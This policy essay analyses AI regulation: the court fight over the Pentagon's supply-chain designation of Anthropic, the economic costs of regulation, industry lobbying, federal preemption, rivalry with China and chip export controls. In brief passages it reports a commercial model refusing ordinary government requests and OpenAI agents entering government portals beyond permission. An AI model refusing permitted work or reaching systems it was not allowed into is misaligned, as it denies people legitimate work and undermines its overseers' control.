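In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had acted. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war. But Anthropic had shown that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government's lawyers largely gave up the argument. Their remaining argument was that the government could not trust a company that criticised it in the press.

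Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things. Judge Gregory Katsas in Washington concluded that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He accepted that Anthropic may have "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law depends on what a supplier does, regardless of its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

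The two judges' views of the technology are compatible. An installed copy of Claude can't change, but Anthropic trains the next version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. These tests should catch an obvious refusal, though they can't cover everything that might happen in a war.

The Pentagon has a serious case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) writes that a vital supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. An elected government, unlike Anthropic, also answers to voters for how it fights. If every supplier added its own exceptions, commanders would have to remember which models they could use for which tasks.

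This is a good argument for buying from somebody else, and nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to do that. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he also said the two limits concerned broad kinds of use, not decisions about particular operations. This is a much weaker argument for ordering contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. Judge Lin found no authority for that order in the law Hegseth used.

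The Washington ruling could also affect many other suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that a software company could now count as a risk merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to stop saboteurs, not an American company that builds safety limits openly. Four technology trade groups filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

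Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, a developer that sells to the military has to assume that it could lose more than the contract if it sets a safety limit, and some developers will probably drop such limits before anyone asks them to.

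### Who can ignore the buyer

A purchasing condition affects only companies that want the government's business, and usually only the products they sell to it. Anthropic's military customers use a separate version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the public version. In 2025, the ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A government that demanded stricter safety could likewise end up with a safer model for its own staff while everyone else used the old one.

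The ban on Anthropic has similar limits. Contractors may not use its products "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether this covers, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude, so some contractors may remove all Anthropic products to be safe. But government lawyers told the California court that the designation at issue there left contractors free to use Claude for work that isn't for the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an article on a site run by the law firm Wiley.

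Anthropic warned that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. Yet the Washington court noted that the company's value had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, so a company of that size could afford to refuse. It could just as easily refuse a contract that demanded more safety, but smaller companies that depend on government work could not.

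Governments can extend their influence by setting contract conditions for the whole company instead of the product. A contract that required an audit of everything the developer does, including how it tests unreleased models, would have covered the kind of experiment that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It wouldn't cover a developer that sells only to consumers, or one that publishes its weights and doesn't want government work.

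## What regulation costs innovation and whom it favours

A company can turn down a government contract, but it has to obey a law or leave the market. Critics of AI regulation say that laws reduce innovation more than legislators realise, and that the companies asking for them can most easily afford to comply. Evidence from other industries helps test both claims.

### Four kinds of cost

| Cost | What a company loses | Who feels it most |
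|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Staff time and fees for lawyers and auditors | Small companies, because much of the cost is the same at any size |
| Delay | Sales while a finished product waits | Companies whose products go out of date quickly |
| Uncertainty | Launches and investments it puts off because it can't tell what the law requires | New companies and their investors |
| Products never made | Everything the product would have earned | Customers too, though they never find out |

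Compliance is probably the smallest of these costs for a frontier developer. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies with the most advanced models or largest computing clusters report to it every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the department expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies. That is 333 hours per company, or about $33,500 at the hourly rate California's economists use for lawyers. Trade groups called the estimate far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at up to $815,500 a year.

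Delay can cost much more. If a model would earn $10 billion in the year before its successor replaces it, a 30-day review could cost the developer up to about $820 million, a thousand times the executive's figure, though the true loss would be smaller because some customers would wait. This gap explains why developers care more about the length of a review than about paperwork.

Compliance costs burden smaller companies more. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. These upper bounds mostly concern uses the Act treats as high-risk, such as hiring software. A €400,000 bill is 20% of a €2 million budget, but only 0.04% of a €1 billion training budget.

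Cost estimates for a whole economy are less reliable. Rinehart estimates that one California rule, which makes businesses assess the risks of handling personal data, would cost $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years. He starts from official figures of $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, which total less than $0.8 billion. He also used three AI models to estimate the hours that compliance would take, and their estimates were mostly higher than the official ones but are also guesses.

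The cost of regulatory uncertainty is hard to estimate, but companies do act on it. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) cites Meta, which declined to release an advanced model in the EU because of such uncertainty. Meta's complaint in 2024 was mainly about how Europe's data protection law applied to training on people's posts, so the AI Act was at most part of the reason.

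### Apps that nobody made

That data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. It gave people more control over their personal data and allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's revenue. The best-known study of products that a digital law prevented, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019.

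| What they measured | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Apps available | Down by about a third |
| New apps | Down 47.2% |
| New apps that reached 10,000 installations | Down 43.7% |
| New apps that reached 100,000 installations | Down 40.0% |
| Value of apps to consumers in the long run (from a model) | Down 32% |

The apps that disappeared were mostly little used, accounting for about 3% of total usage. The loss of new apps mattered more. The number of successful new apps fell almost as much as the total, which suggests that an upfront cost eliminates future successes as well as failures. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, the law would have discouraged only those bound to fail, and the number of successes would hardly have changed.

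The study has no proper control group, because the GDPR affected developers around the world. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had caused much of the decline. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and its store lost 116,654 apps in one day, well before the law took effect. The number of apps in Apple's store barely changed in spring 2018.

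This objection is strong against the finding about apps that disappeared, but weaker against the finding about new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can't have been the cause, though the app market may have been maturing anyway. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed, which is a real loss but much less than half.

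Frontier developers are very different because they won't abandon a billion-dollar model to avoid writing a report, and there are too few of them for a law to remove thousands of their products. The finding applies better to the many small companies that build on their models, so it is a good reason to worry about an AI law that covers every app but a poor argument against one that covers five companies. The study also did not include the value of privacy. The share of new apps asking for sensitive permissions fell from about 50% to 44%, partly because it was already falling.

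Investors may have reacted to the GDPR as well. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows that American investors' deals with European startups fell from around 80 a month in 2014 to 50 after the law, while their deals at home rose from 200 to about 350. But European investors also made fewer deals, including in the United States, so the law may not explain the whole change.

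### Why some French firms stop at 49 employees

A French company that hires its fiftieth worker has to set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee, and meet several other obligations. Many companies stay just below that size. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses this threshold to measure how the rules affect invention.

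They found that the share of companies with patents drops sharply just below 50 employees. They also found that companies usually innovated more when demand grew in their export markets, but those just below the threshold responded much less, presumably because growth would have brought the new obligations. From these patterns and a model of the economy, they estimated that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, which would lower yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

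The 5.7% figure depends on the model, but the drop near the threshold is visible in the data. The rules reduced incremental innovation but not radical innovation, because companies that decided to grow past 50 workers aimed for something big enough to justify the cost.

This is mildly reassuring about frontier AI, where developers compete over large advances and all have far more than 50 employees. The cost of a fixed reporting duty also doesn't rise as a company grows, unlike a works council budget tied to payroll. The French result is still relevant to the design of thresholds, because an AI developer could also stay just below one.

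### What is known about AI laws

Direct evidence on AI laws is thin, mostly because the laws are new. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had not. The main reasons were data handling and safety checks, so customers may be better off without some of those features.

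*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, a study published by the International Monetary Fund, looks at share prices around April 2021, when the EU proposed its AI Act. Shares in companies with a larger presence in the EU and faster AI hiring did better than others, especially in high-risk uses of AI. This suggests that investors expected experience with European regulators to become an advantage, but the evidence predates ChatGPT and can't show whether they were right.

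Lobbyists cite much larger figures. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, points to a projection that Colorado's AI law would reduce the state's employment by 40,000 jobs and its output by $7 billion. That law deals with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so even a perfect estimate of its cost would be little help in estimating the cost of safety rules for frontier models.

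### The $600 billion claim

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that, according to CFO Dive, lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates how much the federal government would save through 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws.

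About $39 billion of the saving comes from contractors charging less. The government will spend roughly $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years, and Wagener says AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive. He assumes, without giving evidence, that preemption would raise adoption by 20%, which would raise productivity by 3%. He also assumes that contractors would pass the whole gain on to the government.

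The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts with an estimate by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035. He then credits the whole gain to preemption and assumes that the government collects 17.3% of it in tax.

This is a serious mistake because the researchers compared an economy with AI to one without it. Wagener's calculation therefore assumes that if state laws survive, AI will add nothing to the economy for ten years. He says that "most" of AI's benefits would arrive too late to count, but in his table he credits all of them to preemption.

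The researchers also roughly estimated that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, though they called any such projection premature. Deficit reduction and tax revenue aren't the same thing, but it would be strange if one law about AI raised 40% more than AI itself was expected to save.

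Wagener's own numbers are enough to correct the estimate. If preemption raises adoption by 20%, it accounts for a sixth of the resulting AI use. If economic gains are proportional to use, it also accounts for a sixth of the $561 billion, or about $94 billion. Adding the $39 billion gives roughly $130 billion over ten years, though this total still depends on the unsupported 20%.

Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had estimated the saving at up to $269 billion. He then changed his assumptions about AI's effects, which lowered the estimated saving on contractors from $65 billion to $39 billion and raised the estimated tax revenue from $204 billion to $561 billion.

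Tax revenue also depends on how fast AI makes the economy grow and who earns the money. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports on a Yale model of federal revenue in 2030, in which slow AI growth changes revenue very little and very rapid growth adds $216 billion. Wagener's figure for 2030 is $47 billion. Because the estimates for AI itself vary so widely, any estimate of how state laws affect revenue is very uncertain.

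CCIA's underlying complaint is reasonable, because a company that has to satisfy conflicting rules in several states will spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on its product. A credible estimate would compare AI adoption in states with strict laws to adoption in similar states without them. That would help settle part of the dispute over preemption, which is also about safety and who should make the rules.

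### When rules help

The economist Michael Porter and his colleague Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can make companies more innovative. A company that has to reduce its waste may discover a cheaper way to make its product. This idea, called the Porter hypothesis, has a weak version, in which rules lead companies to innovate, and a strong version, in which companies gain more money from those innovations than they spend complying with the rules.

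The weak version, that regulation can steer invention, has good support. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) found that companies covered by the EU's carbon market produced up to 10% more low-carbon patents than they otherwise would have, without cutting back on other inventions. The strong version, that the resulting innovation covers the cost of complying, has much less support, and companies usually still bear a net cost. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) estimated that American air-quality rules made polluting factories that stayed open 2.6% less productive.

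In AI, the main benefit of regulation may be that it steers invention. A law that required deeper audits would give somebody a reason to invent auditing methods that developers have little reason to fund. Europe's AI Act has already created a small market in compliance checkers, tools that are supposed to tell a company which of the Act's rules apply to it. But helping companies understand a law doesn't make any model safer, so the innovation that regulation prompts isn't necessarily useful.

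Rules can also increase demand by helping customers recognise quality. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display their hygiene grades. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that customers responded to the grades and restaurants became cleaner. A similar grade could help a hospital choose between AI models, provided that it measured a danger the hospital cared about.

Accidents are expensive too. In October 2023 a driverless car made by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Waymo kept expanding under the same state rules. Cruise might have failed commercially anyway,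 but the accident and the company's response to it cost far more than getting its permits did.

Officials can stop a company from selling its product even when no rules exist in advance, as they did when they forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market without a published standard. A developer weighing a law against no law should therefore include the chance of an improvised shutdown. A 30-day review with clear criteria could do less harm to its business than a small chance of losing a product for months.

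### Regulatory capture

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want to be regulated, because rules can keep out competitors. A few companies that each gain a lot from a rule will lobby hard for it, while millions of customers who each lose a little won't bother to object. Regulators also depend on the industry for information and may hope to work there later.

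Fixed costs are the simplest barrier to entry. Suppose a law requires 20 specialists at $1 million a year each.

| Company's yearly revenue | Cost of the law as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $40 billion | 0.05% |
| $500 million | 4% |
| $50 million | 40% |

Ferguson's "moat-digging" remark reflects a suspicion that the largest company might happily pay $20 million a year to get rid of the smallest. The table below helps to judge whether that suspicion is fair by showing what each large developer has asked for. The proposals come mostly from Pielemeier and colleagues, and the right-hand column gives a possible commercial benefit, not a known motive.

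| Company | What it wants | How it could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An agency that can block models, randomly assigned assessors, and whistleblower protection across the industry | Rivals would have to match its spending on safety |
| OpenAI | Safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits in every state law | It already does much of this |
| Google | Yearly audits by established firms, and self-certification before a major release | It would avoid a government veto over its models |
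| Microsoft (in 2023) | Licences for powerful models and the data centres that train them | It owns data centres and can afford the licences |
| Meta | No review before release | It could release models faster |

Every company's position fits its interests to some extent, including Meta's opposition to review, so self-interest is a poor test of whether a proposal is good. A better test is whether the rule would disadvantage the company proposing it. Anthropic's proposal to assign assessors at random would stop the company from choosing a friendly one, so the proposal is hard to see as a trick. Microsoft's proposal to license data centres is easier to suspect, since it would burden small cloud companies far more than Microsoft.

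The laws passed so far give some support to both sides. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Large developers can therefore comply easily. But these laws do little to keep out competitors, because they copy common practice and exempt small companies. They suggest a form of capture in which an industry keeps its own regulatory burden light.

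### What smaller developers object to

Cohere's Aidan Gomez has mainly objected to large companies writing the rules, and an exemption from paperwork doesn't address that objection. The Cato Institute raises a related concern that courts could come to treat the Accord as the standard of good practice for companies that never signed it. A small developer could then lose a lawsuit for failing to copy controls designed for Google.

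Developers of open-weight models can't monitor, repair or switch off copies that other people run. A rule that requires those abilities may cost OpenAI very little but make an open developer's business illegal. This would favour closed companies, even if nobody intended it to. Officials could still justify the rule for a model that helps people build biological weapons, but for weaker models it would remove cheap competition and add little safety.

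Smaller developers don't always oppose rules. In July 2025, Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models' weights, joined dozens of European companies in asking the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. That same month, it agreed to sign the Act's Code of Practice. Mistral may have wanted more time and clearer instructions, or it may have decided that signing would help it sell to European governments.

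### Do size exemptions work?

Legislators usually protect small developers by exempting them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California and New York use the same computation and revenue thresholds. Cohere reportedly had about $240 million in recurring revenue at the end of 2025, so its revenue would have to more than double to reach the $500 million at which most duties begin.

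The French evidence suggests that some companies will stay small to avoid a threshold, but this one probably won't deter many. If crossing it cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue. A company that expects its sales to double won't limit its growth to avoid that cost.

A developer could more easily keep its computation just under 10²⁶ operations. The state laws make this a little harder by also counting the computation used for later changes to a model. A company that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning would exceed the limit, even though neither stage does so alone.

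The bigger weakness is that neither number measures danger. An unprofitable laboratory with a dangerous model would escape most duties, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. Better training methods also make the computation threshold less useful. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models in late 2024, with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

If the law covered models based on a test of what they can do, it would target danger directly, but a small company would have to pay for the test to find out whether it was covered. A government could offer a free basic test and impose the expensive duties only on models that showed dangerous capabilities. It could also keep the revenue limit for paperwork but drop it for rules on the most serious dangers, since a biological weapon is just as harmful if a startup's model helped design it.

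The EU gives small companies help as well as exemptions. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), they get training, standard templates, a direct line for questions and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under official supervision. A company that follows its sandbox plan in good faith also avoids fines under the Act for breaches in the sandbox. These measures reduce the cost of understanding the law without ignoring the danger, but only if officials respond quickly. Otherwise, a startup might save money on compliance but wait six months for a place in a sandbox.

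### Money against regulation

Much of the AI industry's political money has gone toward opposing regulation. If regulation mainly helped the largest AI companies, they and their investors should instead be spending to get more of it.

Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. In November 2026, Brockman joined Altman in calling for limits on superintelligence. The network says it wants a single national framework for AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta had separately set aside about $65 million for state elections by February 2026.

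That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. On these early figures, the side that wants lighter rules had more than eight times as much money. The donors on that side didn't agree on everything, and Andreessen Horowitz also invests in startups that stricter rules might hurt. But the imbalance is hard to reconcile with the idea that the push for AI regulation comes mostly from the big companies.

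Companies also lobby officials directly. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, though much of that concerned subjects other than AI. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Lobbying doesn't always succeed. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

### Officials with a stake in the industry

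Regulators can be captured without any lobbying if officials have their own reasons to want the industry to grow. Since August 2025 the American government has owned about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. That December Trump said the government would take 25% of the revenue from sales of one of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. A Chinese city that has invested in a developer through a guidance fund loses money if a regulator holds up the developer's product. Governments are also customers, and the Pentagon argued for looser safety limits on Claude than its developer, Anthropic, wanted.

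Hopes that AI will fix the budget create a similar temptation. Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, complained that policymakers think they no longer have to be fiscally responsible because AI will solve everything. An official who counts on AI to close the deficit has a reason to believe estimates like CCIA's and to distrust anyone who wants to slow the industry down.

Some officials also have personal investments in AI. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had kept stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied having a conflict of interest, and the White House had given him ethics waivers. He may still be right that regulation protects large laboratories, but the public would more easily trust this view from someone without those investments.

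The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Moving AI testing out of the Commerce Department would similarly separate it from the department's work promoting industry, but a president who wanted faster growth could still appoint people who agreed to lead the new testing agency.

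## State laws, national laws and rival countries

An AI regulator can control only what its law covers, but a developer in California sells to people in Ohio and Germany, competes with laboratories in China, and may publish a model that anyone can copy. Within the United States, Congress and the states are still disputing who should regulate AI.

### Floors and ceilings

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can choose how much to override. A floor sets a minimum and allows stricter state laws, while a ceiling overrides those too. For example, if Congress required developers to report serious accidents within 72 hours, as the FRONTIER Act would, a state could still require reports within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling.

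| The state's own deadline | Deadline under a federal floor | Deadline under a federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days, as in California | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| 24 hours (an invented state) | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| None | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Federal floors can be hard to apply. A state might require reports within 48 hours, but only about accidents that kill someone. Its deadline would be shorter than the federal one, but its law would cover fewer accidents, and a court would probably have to decide whether the state law was more protective.

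A provision in a 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years without setting federal rules in place of theirs. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department team solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous".

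A president can sue a state but can't cancel its laws by order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has made this argument against each of the administration's attempts to override state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The center replied that the commission has no such power.

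Pressure from Washington may still have helped to stop or weaken state AI laws. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill on frontier models "unfixable", and the bill, which a House committee had passed without dissent, died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator with almost 70% of the primary vote. In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. But Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in 2025, before Trump signed his order, so they might have weakened it even without the lawsuits.

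The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. The draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and turned the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal ones that state attorneys general could enforce. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current minimum standards into a federal maximum. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed blocking the state laws.

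The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is narrower. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect children, set rules for businesses that use AI, and decide what they buy themselves. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed turning the Act into a minimum standard that states could exceed.

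### One rule or fifty?

The best argument for a single national rule is that the risks from frontier models cross state lines. A model trained in San Francisco can help someone attack a hospital in Ohio, and Ohio's voters have no say in California's law. Federal agencies also have classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, and there are too few competent testers for all fifty states to hire their own teams.

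Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, adds that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most. His best example, in Keith's report of a debate on 1 December, is laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. But rules that differ only in strictness are less of a problem than rules that conflict. A developer with a 72-hour reporting deadline in one state and a 24-hour deadline in another can meet both by reporting within 24 hours. Under a floor, the strictest state can therefore end up setting the standard for the whole country, which is the industry's objection to a floor.

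States can answer that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. State laws have also already been useful to Congress. The June draft used California's definition of a catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act uses the state's computation threshold. States can also correct a mistake sooner, and Fiefia said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" when discussing the proposed freeze.

Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. This division is sensible, but the FRONTIER Act's first assessment of a leading developer's safeguards might come two years after the bill passed. If the ceiling took effect on the first day, states would lose their power to act long before there was evidence that the federal system worked. Congress could avoid this by starting with a floor and considering a ceiling once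 the federal rules were operating.

None of the three speakers in that debate expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. States may well act first. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in the November elections.

### Would rules hand the lead to China?

National laws have the same problem on a larger scale, because American rules don't bind Chinese developers. This is why Zuckerberg thinks even a month's delay is too risky. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that an American lead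 is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using.

The argument deserves to be taken seriously. A country whose rival uses the best hacking model against it would be much safer with a better model of its own, and being careful wouldn't help if it had fallen behind. But how much a rule matters depends on how far ahead a country is and how long the rule would delay it.

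Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The table compares several delays with the average and shortest gaps.

| Delay | Length | Share of a seven-month lead | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review under the June 2026 order | 30 days | 14% | 25% |
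| Anthropic's delay of its next model | 6 weeks | 20% | 34% |
| Review in the draft order that the White House rejected | 90 days | 42% | 74% |

On these figures, a month's delay would shrink the lead without ending it. If every release comes 30 days late but developers build the next model while they wait, the delays don't add up, and the country stays 30 days behind where it would have been. Disclosure rules and yearly audits don't have to delay a release at all.

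Slowing research is different because the lost time accumulates. If all American developers worked at half speed and Chinese developers carried on as before, a seven-month lead would be gone in 14 months. The lead would probably last somewhat longer, since Chinese laboratories learn from American models and would have less to copy. Rivalry is therefore a weak reason to oppose most of the rules before Congress but a strong reason to oppose a long slowdown by one country, which is why Amodei's pacing plan eventually needs an agreement with authoritarian governments.

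The estimate is almost a year old, and it compares scores on general tests, so the gap could be smaller for a particular danger. Anthropic says the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit that got Fable 5 suspended. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, each month of the gap could also matter much more than it does now.

China's registration rules can delay a public chatbot for months, longer than the American review would take, but they mostly exempt frontier research. They therefore don't show whether Beijing would slow its most advanced research if Washington did.

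A lead in AI also protects a country only if the leading companies can control their own models. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal and several US government pages in 2026. Because the agents were American, a bigger lead over China wouldn't have stopped them.

### Chips as a lever

The American government can influence Chinese AI more through chips than through rules on models. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, a Taiwanese company makes those chips, and the most advanced chipmaking machines come from ASML in the Netherlands. All three companies depend on American technology, so US law can require a licence for their sales almost anywhere in the world.

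The US government used this power inconsistently in 2026. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best. By May 2026, chipmakers had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

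Those approvals, which covered more than four times as many chips as xAI had in Memphis in early 2025, are hard to reconcile with the fear that a month's delay could lose the race. But *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) notes that the orders are marked "not shipped" in the records, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Bessent says Chinese companies ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own chips. So the approvals seem to have had little effect, but American caution was not the main reason.

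Chinese companies could also use data centres in countries such as Malaysia to rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

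The limit is low but not trivial. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, so 750 chips of similar power could train it in about five months. If all the chips approved for China were as powerful as an H200, they would total more than 1,100 times the new threshold.

The rule covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Brazil starts renting its existing chips to a Chinese developer above the limit, its operator needs American permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain a licence. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is American. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

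The rule may not survive a lawsuit. The department used to say that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it supported a bill to change that, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale therefore doubts, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that the department has the authority for every part of the rule. Congress may settle the matter. In early December its leaders agreed to add three bills on chips to the yearly defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. One would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The others deal with chipmaking equipment and tracking where exported chips go.

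Chip controls can give American developers more time, but they don't make any American model safer. Developers may use the time to work on safety or to speed up development. The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, but if they catch up, Washington will no longer be able to use chips as leverage.

### Models that anyone can download

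Suppose the United States had a licensing agency that worked perfectly and refused to license a model because it was too good at hacking. If Chinese developers were seven months behind and published their weights, as most of the leading ones do, the refusal would only delay the danger, because anyone could download an equally capable model about seven months later.

That delay could still be very valuable. Hospitals and banks could use the time to repair the flaws the blocked model had found, which is roughly the purpose of giving trusted partners early access under the June order. But seven months isn't long enough to prepare for everything. Software companies can distribute a repair in days, whereas defences against a new biological weapon might take years. And if an American company published a similar model first, there might be no delay.

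Governments can still regulate the companies that run open models. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many users rent it from cloud providers, which can check who their customers are and refuse suspicious ones. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to monitor and control models in use, and judges that commercial providers already have the basic technology for fifteen. These methods work best when the company running the model cooperates. Users can retrain an open model to remove its built-in safeguards, though a cloud provider's own checks may remain. If the model is small enough, they can avoid the cloud altogether by running it on their own hardware.

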